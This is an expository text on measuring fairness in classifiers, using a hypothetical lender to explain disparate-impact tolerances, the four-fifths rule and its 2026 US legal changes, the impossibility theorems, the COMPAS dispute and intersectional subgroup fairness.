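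With two groups, the choice of reference mostly changes the scale, and an auditor can convert one number into the other. The choice matters more when there are several groups. In the finer age bands, for example, the lender accepts 32% of applicants under 30, which is 16 percentage points below the rate for all older applicants, 12 below the overall rate, and 24 below the rate for people aged 30 to 39, the most successful band. Comparing each band with everyone else changes the reference group each time, so the bands' gaps are not directly comparable. The overall rate gives every group the same reference without anyone having to name a privileged group. The most successful group's rate does too, but that group may be small and its lead may be due to chance.

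### Subtract or divide?

The auditor can also divide one rate by the other. Women's selection rate is 0.70 times men's. The lender refuses 65% of women and 50% of men, so dividing the smaller refusal rate by the larger gives 0.77 instead.

| Event | Women | Men | Difference | Smaller rate over larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts | 35% | 50% | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Lender refuses | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 0.77 |

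The difference is the same size whether one counts acceptances or refusals, but the ratio is not. In this example the two ratios are close because both rates are near the middle of the scale, but they diverge when the rates are near 0% or 100%. If a lender accepts 90% of men and 72% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.80, which seems tolerable. But the lender refuses 10% of men and 28% of women, so women are 2.8 times as likely to be refused.

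Differences have the opposite weakness, because they are always small when both rates are low. Suppose the lender became much stricter and accepted only 14 of the 400 women (3.5%) and 30 of the 600 men (5%). A woman's chance would still be 0.70 times a man's, but the difference would fall from 15 points to 1.5. Similarly, an employer that hires a few people out of thousands of applicants will have a tiny difference in selection rates, even if it hires men at twice the rate of women. A ratio is therefore usually more informative when the outcome is rare, as it is in hiring. But a single decision can then change the ratio a lot. If the lender accepted 1 of the 400 women and 3 of the 600 men, the ratio would be 0.5, and accepting one more woman would raise it to 1.

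Medical statisticians, who face the same problem, often use the odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are 35 to 65 for women and 50 to 50 for men, which gives a ratio of 0.54. Counting refusals instead of acceptances inverts the ratio, so the choice of outcome no longer matters. But few people outside statistics are used to thinking in odds, and a reader may well wrongly conclude from 0.54 that women are about half as likely as men to get a loan.

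### How large a gap is too large?

Exact equality is impractical because even a classifier that treats men and women alike will show some gap in any finite set of applicants, and errors in the recorded labels or attributes will change that gap further. The tolerance ε therefore has to be above zero, and its value has to be chosen because it can't be derived from a theorem.

The tolerance, meaning the largest difference between groups that still counts as fair, can greatly affect the verdict, but papers sometimes don't state it. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression on the German credit data and compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. The share with a good predicted score was 0.81 for men and 0.75 for women, which they recorded as a failure of statistical parity. When they controlled for loan amount, credit history, employment and age, the shares were 0.46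 and 0.49, which they called a minor difference and recorded as a pass. Their unstated tolerance must therefore be at least 3 points and less than 6. They marked the classifier as passing six definitions of fairness, partly passing two and failing eight, and left four untested. A tolerance of 6 points would have changed at least the verdict on statistical parity.

Those figures are more useful for illustrating the method than as evidence about lending to women. The statistician Ulrike Grömping reported in 2019 that the code table circulating with this dataset was wrong and the category labelled as married or divorced women also contains single men.

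With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender fails on statistical parity if the auditor compares women with men, but passes if she compares them with everyone. With a tolerance of 20 points, the lender passes on both comparisons but still fails on predictive parity. Converting the gap in selection rate into loans makes it easier to judge whether 10 points is a lot. If the men's rate stayed the same, reducing the gap to 10 points would take 20 more loans to women, reducing it to 5 would take 40, and closing it would take 60.

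The same tolerance also covers different numbers of people under different definitions. A 10-point gap in selection rate amounts to 40 of the lender's 400 women, but a 10-point gap in true positive rate amounts to 10 of its 100 creditworthy women. An auditor who sets ε = 0.1 for every definition is therefore not equally strict throughout, and she should probably set each tolerance according to how many people it would allow the lender to wrong.

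### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance comes from American employment law, where it marks how large a gap in hiring must be to need explaining. It grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum critical of what followed, recounts the history. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately affected Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court read Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as prohibiting practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination in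 EU law.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths figure is older than the Guidelines and is usually traced to a California advisory committee that settled on 80% in the early 1970s, as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

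In terms of the general measure, the four-fifths rule uses selection as the event, sets no condition, takes the best-off group as the reference, and requires the ratio of the two rates to be at least 0.8. If the lender were an employer, its ratio of 0.70 would fail the rule, and accepting 20 more women would raise it to exactly 0.8. The rule allows a gap of 10 percentage points when the top rate is 50%, 18 points when it is 90%, and only 1 point when it is 5%.

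The agencies meant the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the numbers were small. Researchers who write "ratio ≥ 0.8" into an algorithm as the legal definition of fairness omit these qualifications and the rest of the legal test.

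That test has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. First, the complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. A gap in selection rates is relevant only to the first step. If the lender faced such a test, it would argue at the second step that its classifier predicts repayment, and its equal true and false positive rates might support that argument.

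Courts have also considered which denominator a comparison should use. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. Comparing the make-up of two workforces leaves out who applied for which job, so it can show a large gap even when the employer accepts applicants from every group at the same rate.

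EU law has no equivalent number. Indirect discrimination requires a "particular disadvantage", a phrase that does not specify how large the disadvantage must be.

### American law in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had concluded the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote the opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair. The office argues that liability for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushes employers to choose people by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department had to choose between risking a lawsuit by using a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and discarding the results because of race.

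The opinion would keep disparate impact as a way of detecting intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be job-related by presumption.
- The complainant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap.
- The complainant would also have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists.

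Under this reading, a group difference is still admissible evidence, but it is much weaker on its own. An employer whose screening software accepted women at 0.70 times the rate for men would face little legal risk if it could give a plausible business reason for using the software.

The Office of Legal Counsel criticizes the Guidelines for requiring employers to validate their tests, and counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study alone. It does not discuss the four-fifths rule. That omission matters for its argument that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. This is nearly always true if any gap counts, but a tolerance such as the four-fifths rule is meant to set small gaps aside. The Office's argument about incentives is harder to answer, because a numerical floor on selection rates is also a target, and the quickest way to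 hit a target for a group is to take group membership into account.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the law protects qualified workers of every background by requiring a screening device to measure what the job demands. She thinks this matters more with AI tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A legal test based on intent suits such tools poorly, because a trained classifier can disadvantage a group through proxies without anyone intending it. Supporters and opponents of the doctrine largely agree on how to calculate the gap between groups, but they disagree about whether an unjustified gap is itself a wrong or only evidence that someone meant to discriminate.

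The EEOC had meanwhile put the withdrawal of the Guidelines on its official agenda. The law firm Ogletree Deakins counted ten planned actions on the agenda and noted that an agenda does not change the law. The first action took effect in July, when the commission rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. The proposal to drop the 1978 Guidelines then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

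SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from the main American association of human resources managers, reports that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, a notice on a small business site, dates the vote to 8 December and gives the result as 2–1. It adds that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. This follows from the statute, which the commission cannot repeal.

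On the same day, the EEOC voted to stop collecting the yearly reports in which large companies break down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the commission can still subpoena such data in an investigation. But investigators often used the reports to decide which companies to investigate, and they will have a harder time finding gaps without them.

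National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion does not amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims brought by private parties or under state statutes. The opinion also excludes age discrimination, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race.

Several states have moved the other way. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate-impact liability under state law, for credit as well as employment. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, also cover adverse impact. The state's employment regulations had long adopted the 1978 federal Guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths rule may still apply there despite being withdrawn federally. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the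 ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the most successful group, but it sets no minimum ratio.

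## Why do the definitions disagree about the same classifier?

The lender's classifier accepts creditworthy men and women at the same rate. But its overall acceptance rate is 15 percentage points lower for women, and the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy is 22.9 points lower for women. A better classifier would change these numbers but could not close every gap, because half of the men are creditworthy and only a quarter of the women are. Even a perfect classifier would therefore accept men and women at different rates.

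### One equation for four rates

Take any group of n people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. The group has n·p creditworthy members, of whom the classifier accepts a share TPR. It has n·(1 − p) other members, of whom the classifier accepts a share FPR. So the two-by-two table contains

true positives = n · p · TPR

false positives = n · (1 − p) · FPR

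Precision is the share of true positives among accepted people, so the number of false positives per true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same number:

(1 − p) · FPR / (p · TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranged, this is the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute about American courts:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

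The first factor is the odds that a member of the group is creditworthy, which no classifier can change. These odds are 1/3 for women and 1 for men. If the lender had the same precision and true positive rate for both sexes, the other two factors would also be the same for both, so the men's false positive rate would be three times the women's.

The lender's actual figures satisfy the identity, which gives 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 20% for women and 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for men. The women's lower precision exactly offsets their lower base rate. The table shows what happens if the lender tries to match women to men on another measure.

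| | Accepted | Creditworthy among them | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, now | 140 | 80 | 35% | 80% | 20% | 57.1% |
| Women, at the men's precision | 100 | 80 | 25% | 80% | 6.7% | 80% |
| Women, at the men's selection rate | 200 | At most 100 | 50% | At most 100% | At least 33.3% | At most 50% |
| Men | 300 | 240 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

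In the second row the lender has found a way to reject 40 of the 60 women it now wrongly accepts. That is an improvement, but a man who won't repay is then three times as likely to get a loan as a woman who won't. The lender could not return to a 20% false positive rate for women and keep 80% precision, because 60 false positives would require 240 creditworthy women and there are only 100. In the third row it accepts 200 women, but only 100 women are creditworthy, so at least half of its loans to women go bad however well it chooses.

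The gap in selection rates follows from the same table. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so if two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the lender this is 0.25 × 0.60, which accounts for the whole 15-point gap. When base rates differ, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier does no better than random selection.

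The one way around the identity is for a lender to make no bad loans, which would give it a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for everyone. If it accepted half of the creditworthy people of each sex and nobody else, it would have equal precision and equal error rates without predicting perfectly. The mismatch would then be among the people it refused, where 300 of 350 women (85.7%) would not be creditworthy, compared with 300 of 450 men (66.7%).

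The definitions agree when the lender's applicants are grouped by age. Of the 500 younger applicants, 200 are creditworthy, and the lender accepts 160 of them and 60 of the other 300. The counts for the 500 older applicants are the same. Both groups therefore have a base rate of 40%, a selection rate of 44%, a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 72.7%, so the classifier satisfies every definition that uses only these counts.

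### Independence, separation and sufficiency

*Classification* reduces dozens of published fairness criteria to three. Each requires a different form of statistical independence among the group s, the true label y and the prediction ŷ.

| Criterion | Condition | For a yes-or-no classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | ŷ is independent of s | Equal selection rates (statistical parity) |
| Separation | ŷ is independent of s among people with the same y | Equal true and false positive rates (equalised odds) |
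| Sufficiency | y is independent of s among people with the same ŷ | Equal precision and equal negative predictive value |

When base rates differ, any two of them conflict:

- Independence and sufficiency can never hold together. If the lender accepted the same share of each sex, and the accepted men and women were equally creditworthy, and the refused ones too, then the overall shares of creditworthy men and women would have to be equal as well.
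- Independence and separation can hold together only if the predictions are unrelated to the truth, as the calculation of the 15 points showed. This result needs a label with two values. With three, such as "repays on time", "repays late" and "defaults", exceptions exist.
- Separation and sufficiency can hold together only if the classifier makes no mistakes (or, absurdly, if it is wrong about everyone).

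### The same conflict in risk scores

Many lenders score applicants between 0 and 1 and apply a cut-off later. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines three fairness conditions for such scores. *Calibration within groups* means that among women who score 0.3, 30% are creditworthy, and likewise for men and for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* means that creditworthy women and creditworthy men have the same average score. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who are not creditworthy. The two balance conditions correspond to equal error rates, but they compare average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.

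Their theorem is that all three hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score is perfect. The proof is short enough to run on the lender. If scores are calibrated, the scores of everyone at 0.3 add up to the number of creditworthy people among them. This is true at every score, so a group's scores add up to its number of creditworthy members. Let a be the average score of creditworthy people and b the average score of the rest, the same for both sexes as the balance conditions require. Then

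women: 100a + 300b = 100

men: 300a + 300b = 300

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 200a = 200, so a = 1 and b = 0. Every creditworthy person therefore scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be multiples of each other, and many other values of a and b would satisfy both.

Suppose the lender turns its decisions into a calibrated score by giving each applicant the share of creditworthy people among applicants of the same sex who received the same decision. Accepted women score 0.571 and refused women 0.077, while accepted men score 0.8 and refused men 0.2. Creditworthy women then average 0.47 and creditworthy men 0.68, so creditworthy women appear riskier even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

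The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, with or without access to the protected attribute, so a loan officer who scores applicants by hand faces the same limits.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Some American judges see the score when they decide on bail. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened in the two years after they were scored. It counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. The positive class is "will be rearrested", so a false positive is a person marked as high risk whom the police did not arrest again.

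| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the two middle rows. It also reported the precision figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) and described them as roughly the same. Northpointe based its defense on that similarity. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the different base rates, and it rejects the conclusion of racial bias.

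With these numbers, the identity gives false positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, which match the published rates up to rounding, so both sides had their arithmetic right. With similar precision and different base rates, some gap in error rates was unavoidable, though not necessarily such a large one. If COMPAS had marked as high risk only 52.3% of the black defendants who were later rearrested, the same share as for white defendants, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 32% at the same precision.

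Chouldechova found that the gap remained both when she raised the cut-off, as some critics of ProPublica had wanted, and when she looked only at defendants with few earlier offenses. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the severity of the charge.

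*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Precision depends on the base rate, so the mistake also distorted the table's precision figures, but it hardly changed the error rates. The correction does not address whether rearrest is a good record of crime.

### The case for equal error rates

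A woman who would repay her loan doesn't deserve to be refused, and it seems wrong for her risk of refusal to depend on her sex. *Classification* frames the issue as who is harmed by the classifier's mistakes. Chouldechova calculates this harm for a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants a short sentence and high-risk defendants a long one. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If the choice were between release and twelve months, the Broward County rates would mean that black defendants who were not rearrested received sentences 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

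Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, as well as on how the lender treats its members. For example, two groups of 100 people might both have a base rate of 50%. The lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying and accepts everyone whose probability is above one half.

| | Probability of repaying | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
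| Group A | 50 people at 90%, 50 at 10% | 45/50 = 90% | 5/50 = 10% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Group B | 50 people at 60%, 50 at 40% | 30/50 = 60% | 20/50 = 40% | 30/50 = 60% |

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, its predicted probabilities are correct, and the two groups have equal base rates and selection rates. Group B still has far worse error rates, because it is harder to tell which of B's applicants will repay. With the information it has, the lender can equalize the error rates only by making A's worse, for example by deciding some of A's applications by coin toss.

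One defense of equal error rates starts by asking why B's members are harder to tell apart. Perhaps the lender has always served A and collects the facts that matter for A. *Classification* argues that publishing error rates by group gives a lender a reason to gather better data, and that if nothing improves the rates for one group, it may be wrong to use a classifier for that decision at all. This makes a gap in error rates a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the lender must close the gap.

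Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that unequal false positive rates are not a form of unfairness at all. Long imagines a teacher who grades essays from two discussion sections and is equally fallible with both, so that one in five of the Bs given in each section should have been an A. Section 1 has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. Among students who deserve an A, 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2 get a B. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section.

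Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his essay the same way there. If a difference gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a complaint about it, so it isn't unfair. Equalising the rates would also mean raising grades in one section or lowering them in the other purely because of how many good essays each section contained.

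In his second argument, Long reverses the consequences of a COMPAS score by imagining a city that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher risk threshold for black defendants, so a white defendant could get the money when an equally risky black defendant did not. In the actual case, equalizing the rates favors the disadvantaged group, and Long suspects this is why the criterion looks attractive.

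The first argument depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine Filbert in the other section. If he hands in the same essay, Long is right. If we fix only that he deserves an A, and let him write the way deserving students in each section tend to write, he is better off in section 1. The first comparison seems natural for essays but less obviously so for loans. Career breaks are six times as common among the lender's female applicants as among the men, so a creditworthy woman who imagines applying as a man should probably imagine a different file too. She therefore has a reason to prefer the other group, though her complaint is about the lender's use of career breaks.

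Long grants that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining many harmless people from one neighbourhood may do damage that grows with their number, and unequal rates can be a sign that a score overstates one group's risk. He also accepts different cut-offs for different groups when mistakes harm one group more, which he thinks may be true of pretrial detention. The difference in harm justifies these cut-offs, whatever the base rates.

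### The case for calibration and precision

If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black ones, a judge who detained everyone at 8 would wrongly detain 20% of the white defendants at that score and 40% of the black ones. Long points out that this is the same as having accurate scores and openly setting a lower bar for detaining black defendants. A judge who learned of the difference would also have a reason to consider race when reading the score, which is the opposite of what most people want from the score.

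*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) gives an example in which equal error rates would still leave men worse off than women. A film service tells its users how likely they are to enjoy each film, and they watch those above 50%. Its predictions lead men and women to watch equally many films that they shouldn't have. But the men had about a 10% chance of enjoying those films, while the women had about a 40% chance. If an enjoyable film is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the average loss per mistake is 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

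The main weakness of calibration is that a lender can satisfy it while treating a group very badly. Suppose the lender studies each man's file carefully but gives every woman a score of 0.25, the women's base rate. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but with a cut-off of one half the lender refuses all 400 women, including the 100 who would repay. Long argues that calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because fairness also requires the lender to be as accurate as it can be. That seems right.

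Requiring calibration may also change little in practice. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces nearly calibrated scores for each group if the model can detect group membership. In the chapter's example, a model that predicts income from US census data has nearly calibrated scores for the three largest racial groups.

Calibration is not always necessary for fairness either. Loi and Heitz describe a judge who sees only "high risk" or "low risk" labels, set so that men and women have equal error rates, which makes the labels uncalibrated between the sexes. If the harm that matters is being kept in prison needlessly, men and women who would not reoffend suffer it equally often, so neither sex is worse off. In the film example, the people who use the scores gain or lose by them, whereas the judge uses scores about other people.

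Equal precision and calibration are different criteria, although the COMPAS debate often treated them as the same. Groups A and B have perfectly calibrated probabilities and the same cut-off, but precision is 90% for A and 60% for B. Precision, like error rates, depends on how risk is distributed within each group.

### The case for equal selection

Statistical parity suits someone who thinks every group is equally entitled to favourable predictions. It also does not rely on recorded outcomes, which helps anyone who suspects that those records reflect past injustice. Chouldechova finds it well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, where it would mean labelling the same share of every group as high risk even if the groups reoffend at different rates.

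A careless or hostile decision-maker can easily satisfy a requirement of equal selection rates. In an example from *Classification*, a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The second group's hires perform worse, which gives the company a record that seems to justify its low opinion of them. The chapter likens this to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives and then replace them with white men when the firm does badly.

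This objection is mostly about careless choosing, and an employer could choose carefully from both groups. But even if the lender chose perfectly, 100 of the 200 women it accepted would be unable to repay, and a default hurts the borrower too. The case for equal selection is stronger where acceptance gives people a chance to become qualified, as with a training place, than where it leaves unqualified people in debt.

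*Classification* compares the options on 2003 Federal Reserve credit data for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. One cut-off for everybody was more profitable than equal error rates, which were more profitable than equal selection. Equal selection also gave Black applicants a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants. The analysis only adjusted cut-offs on an existing score, so a lender that could retrain its model might lose less profit.

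### How close the criteria can come

If an auditor tolerates some difference between groups, a classifier can more easily meet several definitions at once, but how much this helps depends on the base rates. For COMPAS, giving black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would have required a precision of about 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova finds that allowing even small differences in precision permits a wide range of error rates, and she thinks that giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best choice. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as the tolerance on all three of their conditions shrinks towards zero, either the groups' base rates must approach equality or the score must approach perfect prediction.

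Another option is to keep calibration and drop one of the two balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that this is sometimes possible, and that the best method is to withhold information. For randomly chosen members of the group with the better scores, the tool reports only that group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues call this finding unsettling, since few doctors or judges would accept randomly discarding what they know about someone.

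The lender can't use this method. Creditworthy women average 0.47 on its calibrated score. If the lender ignored everything it knew about the men, each man would score 0.5, so creditworthy men would still average higher. To use the method, it would first need better information about the women.

The impossibility results apply when a single output must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions, made by applying the same cut-off to everyone's score, to have equal error rates. They prove that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions with equal error rates exactly when, in every group, the share of creditworthy people is at least the cut-off among those accepted and below it among those refused.

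The lender already meets this condition at a cut-off of one half. Among the applicants it accepts, 57.1% of women and 80% of men are creditworthy. Among those it refuses, 7.7% of women and 20% of men are. The two-valued score above is therefore calibrated, and applying the cut-off to it reproduces the lender's present decisions, which have a 20% error rate for both kinds of mistake in both sexes.

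But the cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan costs the lender twice as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should accept only applicants who score above two thirds. With the same scores, it would then accept 300 men and no women. Different decisions might still satisfy both criteria at that cut-off, and Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative features always make this easier. On the COMPAS data, their method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a credit example, it gave the lender more profit and creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan than leaving out the sensitive features did.

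The method's drawback is that the score sometimes has to be less precise than the data allow. A lender that could see the more precise estimates would want to decide differently, and accepted men and women would still repay at different rates.

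## Can a classifier treat every group equally and still disadvantage a combination of groups?

The lender's classifier does exactly that. It accepts 80% of creditworthy applicants of each sex and 80% in each age band, and in all four groups it accepts 20% of the applicants who are not creditworthy. An auditor who checks sex and then age will find that it satisfies equalised odds both times. She sees the problem only when she combines the two attributes:

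| Creditworthy applicants accepted | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30/50 = 60% | 130/150 = 86.7% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Older | 50/50 = 100% | 110/150 = 73.3% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Both ages | 80/100 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |

A creditworthy younger woman has a 40% chance of refusal, while the lender accepts every creditworthy older woman. If the lender accepted 80% of creditworthy applicants in every subgroup, it would accept 40 younger women, 40 older women, 120 younger men and 120 older men. Instead, it accepts 10 fewer younger women, 10 fewer older men, 10 more older women and 10 more younger men, so the differences cancel within each sex and each age group.

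If the acceptance rate is 80% for each sex and each age band, the number of creditworthy younger women accepted determines the numbers in the other three groups. That number cannot be lower than 30, because the classifier would then have to accept more than 50 creditworthy older women, and there are only 50.

### Counting the subgroups

Roy and colleagues write the collection of subgroups for k binary protected attributes as

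SG = { s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₖ, where each sᵢ is either gᵢ or ḡᵢ }

A subgroup contains everyone who has the same value for every protected attribute. The lender has two binary attributes, so it has four subgroups. In general, k binary attributes give 2^k subgroups, which is 8 for three attributes and 1,024 for ten.

The number of subgroups grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the subgroups for a modest European list of three binary attributes (such as being non-white), gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 8 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, without age. Adding the lender's four finer age bands would make 10,368, about ten times the lender's number of applicants. Some subgroups would be nearly empty because "non-white" overlaps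 with ethnic background, and rates measured on very small subgroups are unreliable.

Marginal fairness, which is checked on each attribute separately, imposes far fewer constraints than fairness across every combination of attributes. With ten binary attributes, requiring equal true positive rates on each attribute gives 10 equations, while requiring equal rates in all 1,024 subgroups gives 1,023.

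Fairness across subgroups does imply fairness across groups. A group's true positive rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so if every subgroup's rate is within some tolerance of the overall rate, every group's rate is too. The same is true of selection rates, false positive rates and precision.

### Disadvantages that add up, and disadvantages that do not

Legal scholars distinguish cumulative discrimination, in which each protected ground adds a separate disadvantage, from intersectional discrimination, in which the grounds cannot be separated. Roy and colleagues illustrate cumulative discrimination with a minimum height requirement for security jobs, which most disadvantages women of nationalities with a shorter average height.

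Suppose that four equally large subgroups apply, and that 80% of the men and 60% of the women from country A are tall enough, compared with 60% of the men and 40% of the women from country B. Women's pass rate is 20 percentage points below men's in each country, and the rate for country B is 20 points below that for country A for each sex. Women from B are therefore 40 points behind men from A. An auditor who checks sex and nationality separately finds a 20-point gap each time. If she tolerates gaps of up to 20 points, she approves the rule on both checks and misses the 40-point gap.

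Roy and colleagues illustrate intersectional discrimination with a ban on headscarves at work, which some German kindergartens have imposed on teachers. Such a ban affects religious Muslim women but not other women or Muslim men. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, half of them women, a tenth of each sex is Muslim, and 30 of the 50 Muslim women wear a headscarf. The ban affects 60% of Muslim women, 30% of Muslims and 6% of women. The larger groups dilute the effect here, whereas at the lender the effects on different subgroups cancel out. A check on sex alone would therefore probably pass the ban.

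Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, separate the two kinds with an interaction term. For the lender's creditworthy applicants it is

P(ŷ = + | younger women) − P(ŷ = + | older women) − P(ŷ = + | younger men) + P(ŷ = + | older men)

This gives 60 − 100 − 86.7 + 73.3 = −53.3 points. Being younger lowers a creditworthy woman's chance of a loan by 40 points and raises a creditworthy man's by 13.3 points. The interaction term is the difference between these two effects. In the height example the term is 40 − 60 − 60 + 80 = 0, because the two disadvantages simply add together.

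Kanubala and Valera reserve the word "intersectional" for cases where the interaction is not zero but neither attribute makes a difference by itself. The lender's true positive rates fit this definition. Under the headscarf ban, women as a whole and Muslims as a whole also do worse, so it counts as "compounded" discrimination. The classification also depends on whether one compares rates by subtracting or dividing. In the height example, women from A pass at 0.75 times the rate of men from A, and so do men from B. Applying both ratios to the rate for men from A predicts a rate of 45% for women from B, but their actual rate is 40%. The rule is therefore purely cumulative when measured in differences but has an interaction when measured in ratios.

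Kanubala and Valera then generated artificial loan data with known kinds of bias and applied several published measures of intersectional fairness. The measures responded more strongly to additive or compounded bias than to a pure interaction, which Kanubala and Valera regard as a mismatch with the legal idea. This matters less if the aim is to measure how badly a subgroup fares, because a refused applicant loses the same loan whether her disadvantage is a sum or an interaction. The difference matters more to someone choosing which checks to run or a lawyer deciding which claim to bring.

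EU law gives such a lawyer little help. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a lecturer could not get a survivor's pension for his partner because the scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60. Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until he was past that age. The European Court of Justice found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination. By the same reasoning, the lender's younger women could not base a claim on their true positive rate, since men and women have equal rates overall, and so do the age bands.

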